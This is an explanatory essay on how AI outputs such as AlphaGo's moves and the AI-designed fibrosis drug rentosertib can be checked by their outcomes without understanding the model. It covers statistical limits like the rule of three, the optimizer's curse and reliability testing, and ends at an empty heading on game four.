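# Verifying AI discoveries without understanding the mechanism: AlphaGo and AI-designed drugs

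## What does it mean to check a result without understanding it?

People sometimes accept an AI system's output because it works in practice, even though nobody can fully explain how the system produced it. The best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A more recent example, with much more at stake, is a drug whose molecule came from a generative model, which is a program that learns from many existing examples, in this case chemical structures, and produces new ones.

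In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked so odd that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Hassabis (2026), who heads DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

Rentosertib is a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the protein the drug should act on and another to generate the molecule. If regulators approve rentosertib, they will do so because patients who took it did better than patients who did not, even though nobody will have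 retraced the steps by which the model arrived at its structure.

### Two things called "mechanism"

The "mechanism" of an AI discovery can mean the model's process, which is how the AI arrived at its output, or the output's mechanism, which is how the move or molecule produces its effect on the board or in the body. A person can know either of these without the other, so it is ambiguous to say that people trust AlphaGo's moves and AI-designed drugs without knowing the mechanism.

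Rentosertib blocks TNIK, an enzyme linked to several of the signalling pathways that drive scarring. Ren and colleagues measured the strength of this effect in the laboratory and found that a concentration of 31 nanomolar halves the enzyme's activity. The result would be the same if a chemist had drawn the molecule by hand. Researchers can therefore know what the drug does to TNIK without understanding the generative model.

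The reverse also happens, when people understand how a drug was found but not how it works. Drug researchers often test very large numbers of compounds and keep the ones that have a useful effect, which Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* describes as one of the usual routes to a new drug. They know they chose a compound because it had an effect in the test that the others did not, but how it produces that effect may remain unknown for years.

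Both kinds of knowledge come in degrees, and for rentosertib both are partial. The designers told the model which pocket of TNIK to aim for, required a chemical bond at one point in it, and favoured structures with a water-repelling part that would fill a cavity at the back. Chemists then made some of the proposed compounds and improved on the first ones, which dissolved poorly and broke down too quickly in liver preparations. Much of the process is therefore known, but not why the model generated these structures rather than others that would have met the same requirements. How the drug works is also uncertain. At somewhat higher concentrations than it needs to block TNIK, it blocks a number of other enzymes, several of which play a part in fibrosis, so a benefit in patients would not by itself prove that TNIK was responsible.

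### Outcome checks, opacity and verification range

Suppose a commuter's phone suggests an unfamiliar route to work, based on travel times from a neural network. The commuter tries the route for a month and gets in ten minutes earlier than before. This is an outcome check, which judges a result by what happens when someone uses it, rather than by the reasoning behind it. The commuter doesn't know how the network arrived at its travel times, and perhaps nobody does. Opacity means that people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output in terms they understand. The commuter could still find out why the new route is quicker without learning anything about the network. For example, a map might show that the route avoids a level crossing.

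All the trips took place on dry weekday mornings. Those conditions are the verification range, the circumstances in which someone has observed the outcome. A snowy Saturday is outside it. For a Go program, the range is the opponents it has faced and the positions that came up. For a drug, it is the patients who took it, the doses, how long they took it, and what the doctors measured.

A neural network can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. A network is a long chain of arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in it, called weights, until the outputs fit the data. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that all the weights are open to inspection. People lack a translation of the arithmetic into statements about the things the network deals with, such as proteins or Go stones. The opacity is in the trained network, not the training procedure.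 Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, note that beginners' courses often have students program the procedure themselves.

A long computation is not necessarily opaque. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, with the help of a computer that checked 1,834 cases over more than a month. No human can go through that proof step by step. But as Duede and Davey stress, the two mathematicians knew at every point what the computer was doing, because it followed the same steps they would have, only faster. If a trained neural network had classified all 1,834 cases as fine, their only evidence would have been its record on other cases, and philosophers disagree about whether such a record can ever give knowledge.

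### How AlphaGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, regardless of the margin.

Go has too many possible sequences of play for any computer to search them all. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. That gives roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences, compared with about 10^123 for chess. A Go program has to limit both how many moves it considers at each turn and how far ahead it looks, and AlphaGo uses a separate neural network for each.

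The policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues first trained it on 30 million positions from human games to predict the expert's move, and it was right on 57% of new positions. They then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. The only feedback was the final result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the moves from won games more likely. In a sense, a huge number of outcome checks produced AlphaGo. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

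The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on complete games, in which neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, and the network memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on others, so checking it only on the training games would have made it look much better than it was. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the gap almost closed, with an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on others.

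AlphaGo combines the two networks in a tree search. Before each move it runs many simulations of possible play from the current position, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore favours moves that a human expert might play at first, then shifts towards moves that have led to good evaluations.

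When a simulation arrives at a position that the search has not yet explored, the program evaluates it as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of a very fast and rather crude playout to the end of the game, and λ sets the balance between them. An even balance, λ = 0.5, played best. V then feeds into the averages for all the moves on the line, and when the search is over AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

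Engineers can inspect much of how AlphaGo works. For any move, they can look up how many times the search visited it and what chance of winning the program gave it. But nobody can say, in words a Go player would recognise, why the value network rates one position above another. The builders sometimes had to guess why their own program behaved as it did. For example, the search worked better with the policy network that had only imitated humans than with the stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues say this is "presumably" because humans choose a more varied set of promising moves.

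### How a drug reaches patients

Drug development usually starts from a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to play a part in the disease. Researchers then look for a compound that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals before giving it to people. A 2022 law ended the legal requirement for animal tests in the United States, according to Fierce Biotech. The country's drug regulator, the FDA, has since issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations (FDA, 2026). The rule still allows animal studies and does not change the standard of evidence.

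Trials in people come in phases, and FDA's *Step 3* gives their usual scale. In phase 1, researchers look for a tolerable dose and immediate side effects in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, over several months. In phase 2, they give the drug to as many as several hundred patients for up to two years, which is still too few people to show whether it helps. They test that in phase 3, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and also find less common side effects that the smaller trials can miss. After approval, they continue to look for side effects in several thousand more patients in phase 4.

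Most drug candidates fail in clinical trials. By the FDA's figures, about 70% get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those get through phase 3, so only 6 or 7 in every 100 pass all three. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of generative chemistry, gives a similar figure of 7.9%.

A win at Go is enough to show that a program succeeded, but a patient's recovery doesn't by itself show that a drug worked. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, for example, runs a very uneven course, so a patient who holds steady on a new drug might have held steady anyway. Trials therefore compare patients who receive the drug with patients who receive a placebo, an inactive copy of it. Patients are assigned to the two groups by chance, which is called randomisation, so that apart from the treatment the groups differ only by luck. In a double-blind trial, neither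 the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group.

The researchers also have to choose the trial's endpoint, the outcome they will measure, beforehand. Ideally it would be something patients care about, such as survival, but that can take many years to observe. Many trials therefore use a surrogate endpoint. Under the official US definition, which ACRP's *Surrogate Endpoint* reproduces, researchers expect a surrogate to predict the benefit, based on other evidence, but it does not measure the benefit itself. EUPATI's *Surrogate endpoint* gives the example of blood pressure, which may not matter to a patient in itself but is a risk factor for strokes and heart attacks. In lung fibrosis, the common choice is forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can forcibly breathe out. A drug that succeeds on a surrogate endpoint has passed an outcome check, but one that tests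 the outcome that matters only indirectly.

### The two cases compared

AI has made it much quicker to propose a molecule. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company, which developed rentosertib, now takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a candidate drug, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. The paper adds that this speed matters only if the drugs prove safe and effective in trials. Trials still take about as long as they did before. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had entered rentosertib's phase 3 trial. Treatment lasts 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the phase if things go well.

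Silver and colleagues, by contrast, could test AlphaGo in 495 games against other Go programs, and it won 494. The programs had five seconds per move, so a 150-move game would take less than 15 minutes.

| | A move by AlphaGo | An AI-designed drug |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The program wins the game | Patients do better on the endpoint than patients on placebo, and the side effects are tolerable |
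| How fast the outcome appears | Minutes against another program, hours against a person | Months or years per trial; *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for all clinical development |
| What it costs to find out | Computer time | A large part of a development bill that averages about $879 million, on data from 2000 to 2018 in the same review |
| How often the test can be repeated | Millions of times | A few times, with new patients for each trial |
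| What an undetected failure costs | A lost game | Harm to patients, or years on a drug that does nothing for them |

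## How much can a run of good outcomes prove?

Suppose a Go program wins 60 games in a row, and nobody can learn anything useful by looking inside it. Its observed loss rate is zero, but a program that loses one game in 50 would also win 60 in a row about 30% of the time. The record therefore can't distinguish that program from a perfect one, and can only rule out programs that lose much more often.

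### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a system fails on any one trial. If p stays the same throughout and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

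p ≈ 3/n

A system with a failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of getting through n trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of keyhole operations on more than 30 patients without a death or complication.

Under the rule of three, a program that has won all of its n games could still have a loss rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 60 straight wins, that limit is 3/60, or 5%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 straight wins. A single loss raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so AlphaGo's 494 wins in 495 games against other programs are consistent with a loss rate of up to nearly 1% against those programs.

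This calculation starts from an assumed loss rate and gives the probability of the record, so it doesn't show a 95% probability that the loss rate is below 5%. Finding the probability of a loss rate requires a prior, a statement of how likely the various loss rates were before the games began. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for an observer who starts with no knowledge. After a system has run for some time without failing, such an observer should give it an even chance of running that long again. So after 60 wins, the observer should give roughly even odds that the next 60 games include a loss.

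The upper 95% limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that choosing the limit out of caution may backfire in a later decision that relies on it. If 60 patients have all survived a new operation and the old one kills 1% of patients, a surgeon who takes the 5% limit as the new operation's death rate will stay with the old one, however safe the new one is.

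The same equation gives the number of patients needed to detect a rare side effect. If a drug causes a reaction in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 3/p = 30,000 patients taking the drug for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. In a phase 3 trial of 3,000 patients, with half of them on placebo, that chance is about 14%. A single case would also be weak evidence that the drug caused it, because people fall ill for other reasons.

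All of this depends on the trials being independent. If a Go program always answers the same moves in the same way, and its opponent keeps repeating the same opening, 60 games may amount to only a few separate tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when assessors cannot rule out dependence between tests, some failures can, oddly, help their confidence in a reliability target grow towards certainty. A possible explanation is that an unbroken run of successes might come from tests that repeat one another, and a few scattered failures make that less plausible.

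### When use differs from the test

The limit of 3/n applies only to trials like the ones in the test. Let w be the share of actual use that falls outside the verification range. The overall failure rate is then

f = (1 − w) × f_in + w × f_out

where f_in is the failure rate inside the range and f_out the rate outside it. Testing puts a limit on f_in. It puts none on f_out, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

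Suppose 3,000 trial patients took a drug and none had a certain serious reaction, so f_in is at most about 0.1%. The trial excluded people with kidney disease, but after approval they make up a fifth of the patients, and 2% of them have the reaction. The overall rate could be 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%, almost five times the limit from the trial. Testing another 30,000 people without kidney disease would hardly change this, because it could only reduce the 0.08% that their group contributes.

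If we know nothing about f_out, the only safe upper limit on the overall failure rate is (1 − w) × 3/n + w. With 60 straight wins and a tenth of games outside the range, the limit is 14.5%, and no number of further wins could bring it below 10%.

A careful report therefore states which cases its success rate covers. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes an AI system that translates plain descriptions into a formal language for engineering models and revises its output until a check finds no errors. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but the paper limits that figure to cases drawn from the mixture it tested, with four underlying models.

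A range can be very narrow. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. One of their ranges covers a single version of the software on a dry day in a city, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second. The next speed band is a different range. In their made-up log for the first range, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor trying to use the data cautiously could still make a dangerously optimistic claim.

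Littlewood and Strigini thought that an assessor who measured f_in could not then correct for the new conditions, at least for the software of their time. The same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. To make the correction, the assessor would have to measure how demanding an environment is, and they knew of no way to do that.

In these examples w depends on who happens to use the system, but an adversary can choose it. A player who finds one kind of position in which a Go program blunders can steer every game towards it, so that w approaches 1 and the overall failure rate approaches f_out, even if such positions are rare in ordinary play. Researchers have beaten very strong Go programs in this way. The value of w can also rise without an adversary, for example when doctors prescribe a drug to the kinds of patients that the trials left out.

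### The cost of picking the winner

The discussion so far has assumed that someone chooses a system before testing it. In AI-driven discovery, researchers often choose after testing. A program generates many candidates and scores them all, and the researchers keep the one with the best score. On average, that score is too high, even if the scoring method is unbiased for each individual candidate.

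Imagine 1,000 candidate molecules. Their true quality follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement adds a random error with the same distribution, so

score = true quality + error

The variances of quality and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives formulas that put the largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution at about 3.24 on average, so the best score will be about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to any particular score, which means that about 2.3 of the winner's 4.6 is true quality and the rest is luck.

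The search was still worth doing, because a molecule with a true quality of 2.3 is better than about 99% of the candidates. But if the test's errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the best score would rise to about 7.2 and the winner's true quality would fall to about 1.4. Researchers who looked only at the scores would think the noisier test had found the better molecule.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose A is the chosen candidate, which has the highest score, and B is the one with the highest true value. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (its score minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. Nobody picked B for its score, so B's error averages zero, and A's error must average zero or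 more.

The winner's score tends to be too high even when there are few candidates. With three equally good options and errors of standard deviation 1, it is too high by 0.85 on average, and with ten options by 1.54. This excess shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in that paper's simulation, raising the average excess from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart.

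Selection undermines the rule of three in the same way. Of 1,000 programs that each lose 5% of their games, about 46 will win 60 in a row. Reporting only the record of one of those 46 would suggest that it is better than the rest, when all 1,000 are equally good. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in randomised A/B tests, which compare two versions of something. The changes people choose to launch tend to show exaggerated effects, with confidence intervals that are no longer valid.

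A fresh test removes the bias. Its error did not affect the choice of winner, so it averages zero, and the winner in the example will score about 2.3 the second time. Reporting the original score again does not help, because it still includes the lucky error. Similarly, AlphaGo's first value network did far better on the games it had trained on than on new ones.

The new test's errors must be independent of the first test's. If a molecule scores too high in a laboratory assay because it interferes with the assay's chemistry, it will score too high again when the assay is repeated. If researchers retest ten finalists and report the best result of the second round, they bring back part of the bias that comes from picking the top score.

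The bias can also be corrected without a new test. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior and choosing based on the result, which in the example means halving every score. This removes the bias if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Halving is correct in the example only because quality and error are assumed to have the same spread, and for a new class of molecules both spreads may be unknown.

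### How much reliability testing can show

A 5% loss rate is excellent for a Go player but would be intolerable for an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered black-box testing against a typical aviation requirement, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. In black-box testing, testers feed in inputs and check the outputs without examining the system's internal structure. A system that just meets the requirement fails once in about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

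The requirement is strict but reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for a similar requirement, a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But an observer without prior knowledge would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system a 50% chance of running for another billion without failure.

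Fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward can still take far too long to show that a program is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli projected the trend from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving faults that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

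Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, the chance of two failing together would be tiny, and testers could calculate it from each version's modest, measurable failure rate. In the best-known experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

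The limits these arguments set don't apply to every system. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could check even the aviation requirement in about 16 months if the system receives only one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to run. Fast games between Go programs are much closer to this case than year-long drug trials are.

Looking back after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit they never proposed. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program marking the answers did so correctly.

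### What prior knowledge can save

Knowing how a system works can reduce the testing needed to show that it is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much testing this knowledge can save for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by the human rate per mile.

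Now suppose that the engineers are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues make the least favourable assumption about the remaining 10%: that if the car misses this goal, it is only just worse than a human driver, and so as hard as possible to tell from a good one. The odds that the car is good enough start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. Each clean mile raises them a little, and after n miles they have grown by a factor of

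e^((p − ε)n)

where p is the human rate and ε is the engineers' goal, a hundredth of p. The odds need to grow by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. Engineers who are only 10% confident start at 1 to 9 and need a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, many more than the classical method requires.

The reply to the pessimists is therefore sound, but it depends on how good the reasons for the 90% are. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simple backup systems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these systems by established methods. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody can yet prove the design of the machine-learning core correct, so much of the saving comes from the parts of the car that people understand.

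Prior knowledge also helps when a system is used outside the range where it was verified, but again only if that knowledge is strong. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to move it to another. If the engineers are certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first city's total because the engineers had a stronger reason to trust the car there.

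Engineers can also gather the evidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, but might make only about a thousand test flights before certification. At the start, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, not in the whole lifetime. Those months then supply evidence for the next six months of a larger fleet. The first passengers bear more of the uncertainty than later ones.

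The aircraft argument also relies on some prior probability that the software has no faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the further ahead an assessor looks, the closer the confidence they can justify falls to that probability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* rules out assuming such a probability for self-driving cars, because their software relies on imperfect machine learning. Assessors of such a system can still extend their confidence step by step, but only about as far ahead as the length of its failure-free record.

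## What did AlphaGo's games show about its moves?

AlphaGo won 72 of 73 games in three matches and one online series against professional players. This is good evidence that it played better than its opponents, but much weaker evidence about any one move, even the famous move 37. The record also combines results from several programs that shared a name.

### The match record

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, distinguish the versions of AlphaGo by their opponents. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee, which had larger networks, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against leading professionals around New Year 2017. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes these games as preparation for a match in May 2017 against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.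 Master won that match too, according to Silver and Hassabis (2017) in *AlphaGo Zero*. AlphaGo Zero, the last of the four versions, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself.

| Version | Opponent | Result | Win rates compatible with the result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, on one machine | Other Go programs | 494–1 | 98.9% to almost 100% |
| AlphaGo Fan, on many machines | Fan Hui, formal games | 5–0 | 48% to 100% |
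| AlphaGo Fan, on many machines | Fan Hui, faster informal games | 3–2 | 15% to 95% |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 28% to 99% |
| AlphaGo Master | Professionals online | 60–0 | 94% to 100% |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | 3–0 | 29% to 100% |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 | 96% to 100% |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 81% to 94% |

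The 95% interval for AlphaGo's win rate against Lee Sedol is very wide, from 28% to 99%. AlphaGo would score 4–1 or better only 2.5% of the time if its true win rate were at the lower end, and 4–1 or worse only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end. If the two players were equal, all 32 possible sequences of wins and losses would be equally likely, and six of them give AlphaGo at least four wins. It would therefore do this well about 19% of the time, so the five games alone are not enough to show that it was stronger than Lee.

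DeepMind required more evidence when it compared its own programs. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new version replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. A new version of equal strength would pass that test by luck about 2% of the time.

These intervals also assume that the chance of winning stays the same from game to game, but Lee may have been learning during the match. After he won the fourth game, the Korean commentator Song Taegon told reporters that Lee now seemed to read AlphaGo better, according to the American Go E-Journal (2016).

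The later games make up for much of this weakness. Master won 60 straight games, which by the rule of three limits its loss rate to about 5%, at least in fast online games against similar opponents. AlphaGo Zero then played AlphaGo Lee, the exact version that had beaten Lee, under the match conditions used in Seoul, with two hours for each player. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games, using a single machine with four of Google's AI chips while its opponent used 48. The result shows that a player far stronger than AlphaGo Lee was possible, though it doesn't measure how AlphaGo Lee would do against people.

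This record includes no games between any version of AlphaGo Zero and a human professional. The argument that it would beat one relies on Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. In a tournament with five seconds per move, Zero was rated 5,185, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. Zero's lead over Master implies that it should win about 87% of their games, and it won 89 of 100 in a separate match with two hours per player.

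The rating scale is less reliable for comparing programs with people. Silver and colleagues added the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to the calculation because AlphaGo's ratings are otherwise "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". A program can learn to beat closely related programs by a margin that exaggerates how well it would do against other opponents. The comparison with human players therefore depends heavily on two short matches.

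Once a program wins nearly every game, a handicap is a better measure of its strength. The weaker side starts with extra stones on the board, which makes the game more even. Without a handicap, AlphaGo Fan had hardly lost to Crazy Stone, Zen or Pachi, three of the best earlier programs. When it gave them four stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. Humans now need a handicap as well. According to an interview by Lantz in *Go Lives*, the Chinese program FineArt wins around 90% of casual games when it gives professionals two stones.

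### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game against Lee. At move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, and players normally make it one line lower. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, which professionals thought was too much to give away.

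A participant in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recounts that Michael Redmond, a top professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently thinking it was an input error. Fan Hui, whose commentary Plaat quotes, went from confusion to shock and finally to delight. Lee had gone out to smoke before the move. When he came back, he stared at the board, smiled, sat down and took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

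Hurley's *Where does AlphaGo go now?* reports that AlphaGo estimated only 1 in 10,000 human players would have chosen the move. The estimate probably came from the policy network, which had learned to predict human moves. It measures how unusual the move was, so a terrible move could have received the same figure. But it does show that AlphaGo was doing more than imitating people here, because its search selected the move despite the low probability the network gave it.

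After the match, Fan Hui looked up AlphaGo's data at DeepMind. A few moves before the shoulder hit, the program was predicting that it would play elsewhere, and it switched to the shoulder hit only after Lee's move 36. The move was evidently not part of a long-prepared plan, although Hassabis calls it "a display of incredible foresight".

People could soon partly explain the output's mechanism, meaning how the shoulder hit worked on the board. In Fan Hui's account, it combined with Black's stones on the lower side to create potential across the whole centre, in return for White's territory on the right. *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a blog post by a Go software developer from the day of the game, connects it with two of AlphaGo's earlier moves, 15 and 29. Move 15 had looked far too early by professional standards, but move 29 and the shoulder hit made it work, and AlphaGo ended up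 with ten points of territory there.

Lee resigned after 211 moves. Hassabis describes move 37 as decisive, and Google DeepMind calls it pivotal. These descriptions fit poorly with Lee's comment after the game that he had not felt ahead at any point. If he was right, AlphaGo may already have been winning when it played the move.

### What a win says about a single move

AlphaGo made 106 moves in that game, and the result alone doesn't show how much each one contributed. Crediting move 37 with the win ignores the other 105, along with any mistakes Lee made. AlphaGo's training by self-play had the same problem. Rewarding every move in a won game also rewards the bad ones, so it takes a very large number of games for good moves to be rewarded more than bad ones.

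AlphaGo made a big mistake early in the fifth game of the match and still won, according to Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) mentions an early move, probably the same one, that looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new move". The win doesn't settle which description is right, just as a loss in game two would not have proved that move 37 was bad.

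AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that move 37 was good. Suppose AlphaGo had a 55% chance of winning before the move, and the move either raised this to 60% or lowered it to 50%. A win is then 1.2 times as likely if the move was good as if it was bad. Someone who thought these equally likely before seeing the result should afterwards put the odds at 6 to 5 that the move was good.

A direct test would be to return to the position before move 37 and play the game out many times, with move 37 in half the games and the best alternative in the other half. If the true win rates were 60% and 55%, it would take about 1,500 games with each move to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Professionals would not agree to play that many games, but programs could finish them in two or three days on one machine at 0.4 seconds per move, the pace of AlphaGo Zero's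 training games. The programs would need some randomness in their choice of moves, because otherwise they might repeat the same game.

The answer would still depend on who was playing, because a move that makes the position hard for a human might gain nothing against a program. If both sides played perfectly, the question would have an exact answer. White receives 7.5 points for moving second, and the half point rules out a draw, so every position would then be a win for one side. A move from a winning position either keeps the win or loses it, and if several moves keep it, none is uniquely best. But nobody can calculate perfect play from move 37 of a full-sized game.

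In practice, people judge moves with a stronger program, usually KataGo, which builds on the methods of AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) explains why KataGo suits this work better than similar programs. The others report only a chance of winning, which swings wildly when the score is close. KataGo also estimates the difference in points, and can adjust for different rules and different amounts of compensation for White.

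The points matter because a player who is far ahead can waste a few and still be sure to win, so the error barely changes the chance of winning. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a way around this. Researchers used KataGo to study a Go problem by having it play itself from set positions. They adjusted White's compensation until KataGo rated each starting position as even, so that every point could decide the game. They also did not tell the program which move humans believed to be best.

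Even a stronger program can be wrong. *Analyzing KataGo* tests it on endgame positions that an exact solver can play perfectly, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against the solver. That score is high, but exact checking is possible only in endgames, and move 37 came much earlier. A program's evaluation of its own moves is even less convincing evidence. Google DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, Fan Hui's commentary on game five, works through alternative moves and reports AlphaGo's assessment of them, such as a 56% chance of winning after White's move 26. Those figures explain the program's choices well, but any error in its evaluation would affect both the choice and the assessment.

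KataGo rates move 37 as a good move, though less remarkable than its reputation suggests. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would first have made another exchange of moves and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo's main developer, commenting in *What was so great about Move 37*, writes that strong modern programs' evaluations of the position change little over that move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good.

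The developer adds that a recent KataGo network gives the move about 25% before any search, making it a fairly natural candidate. This doesn't contradict AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's network had learned from human games and estimated how likely a person was to play the move, whereas KataGo's learned from self-play.

These are the best available judgements of the move, and they agree that it was good, but they do not support the claim that it decided the game. KataGo's evaluation is also not fully independent, since KataGo learned by much the same method as AlphaGo and could share some of its errors. The developer doubts that anyone could really explain the move in words, because it depends on judging how the position will turn out 50 to 100 moves later.

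### Game four and the search for a bug

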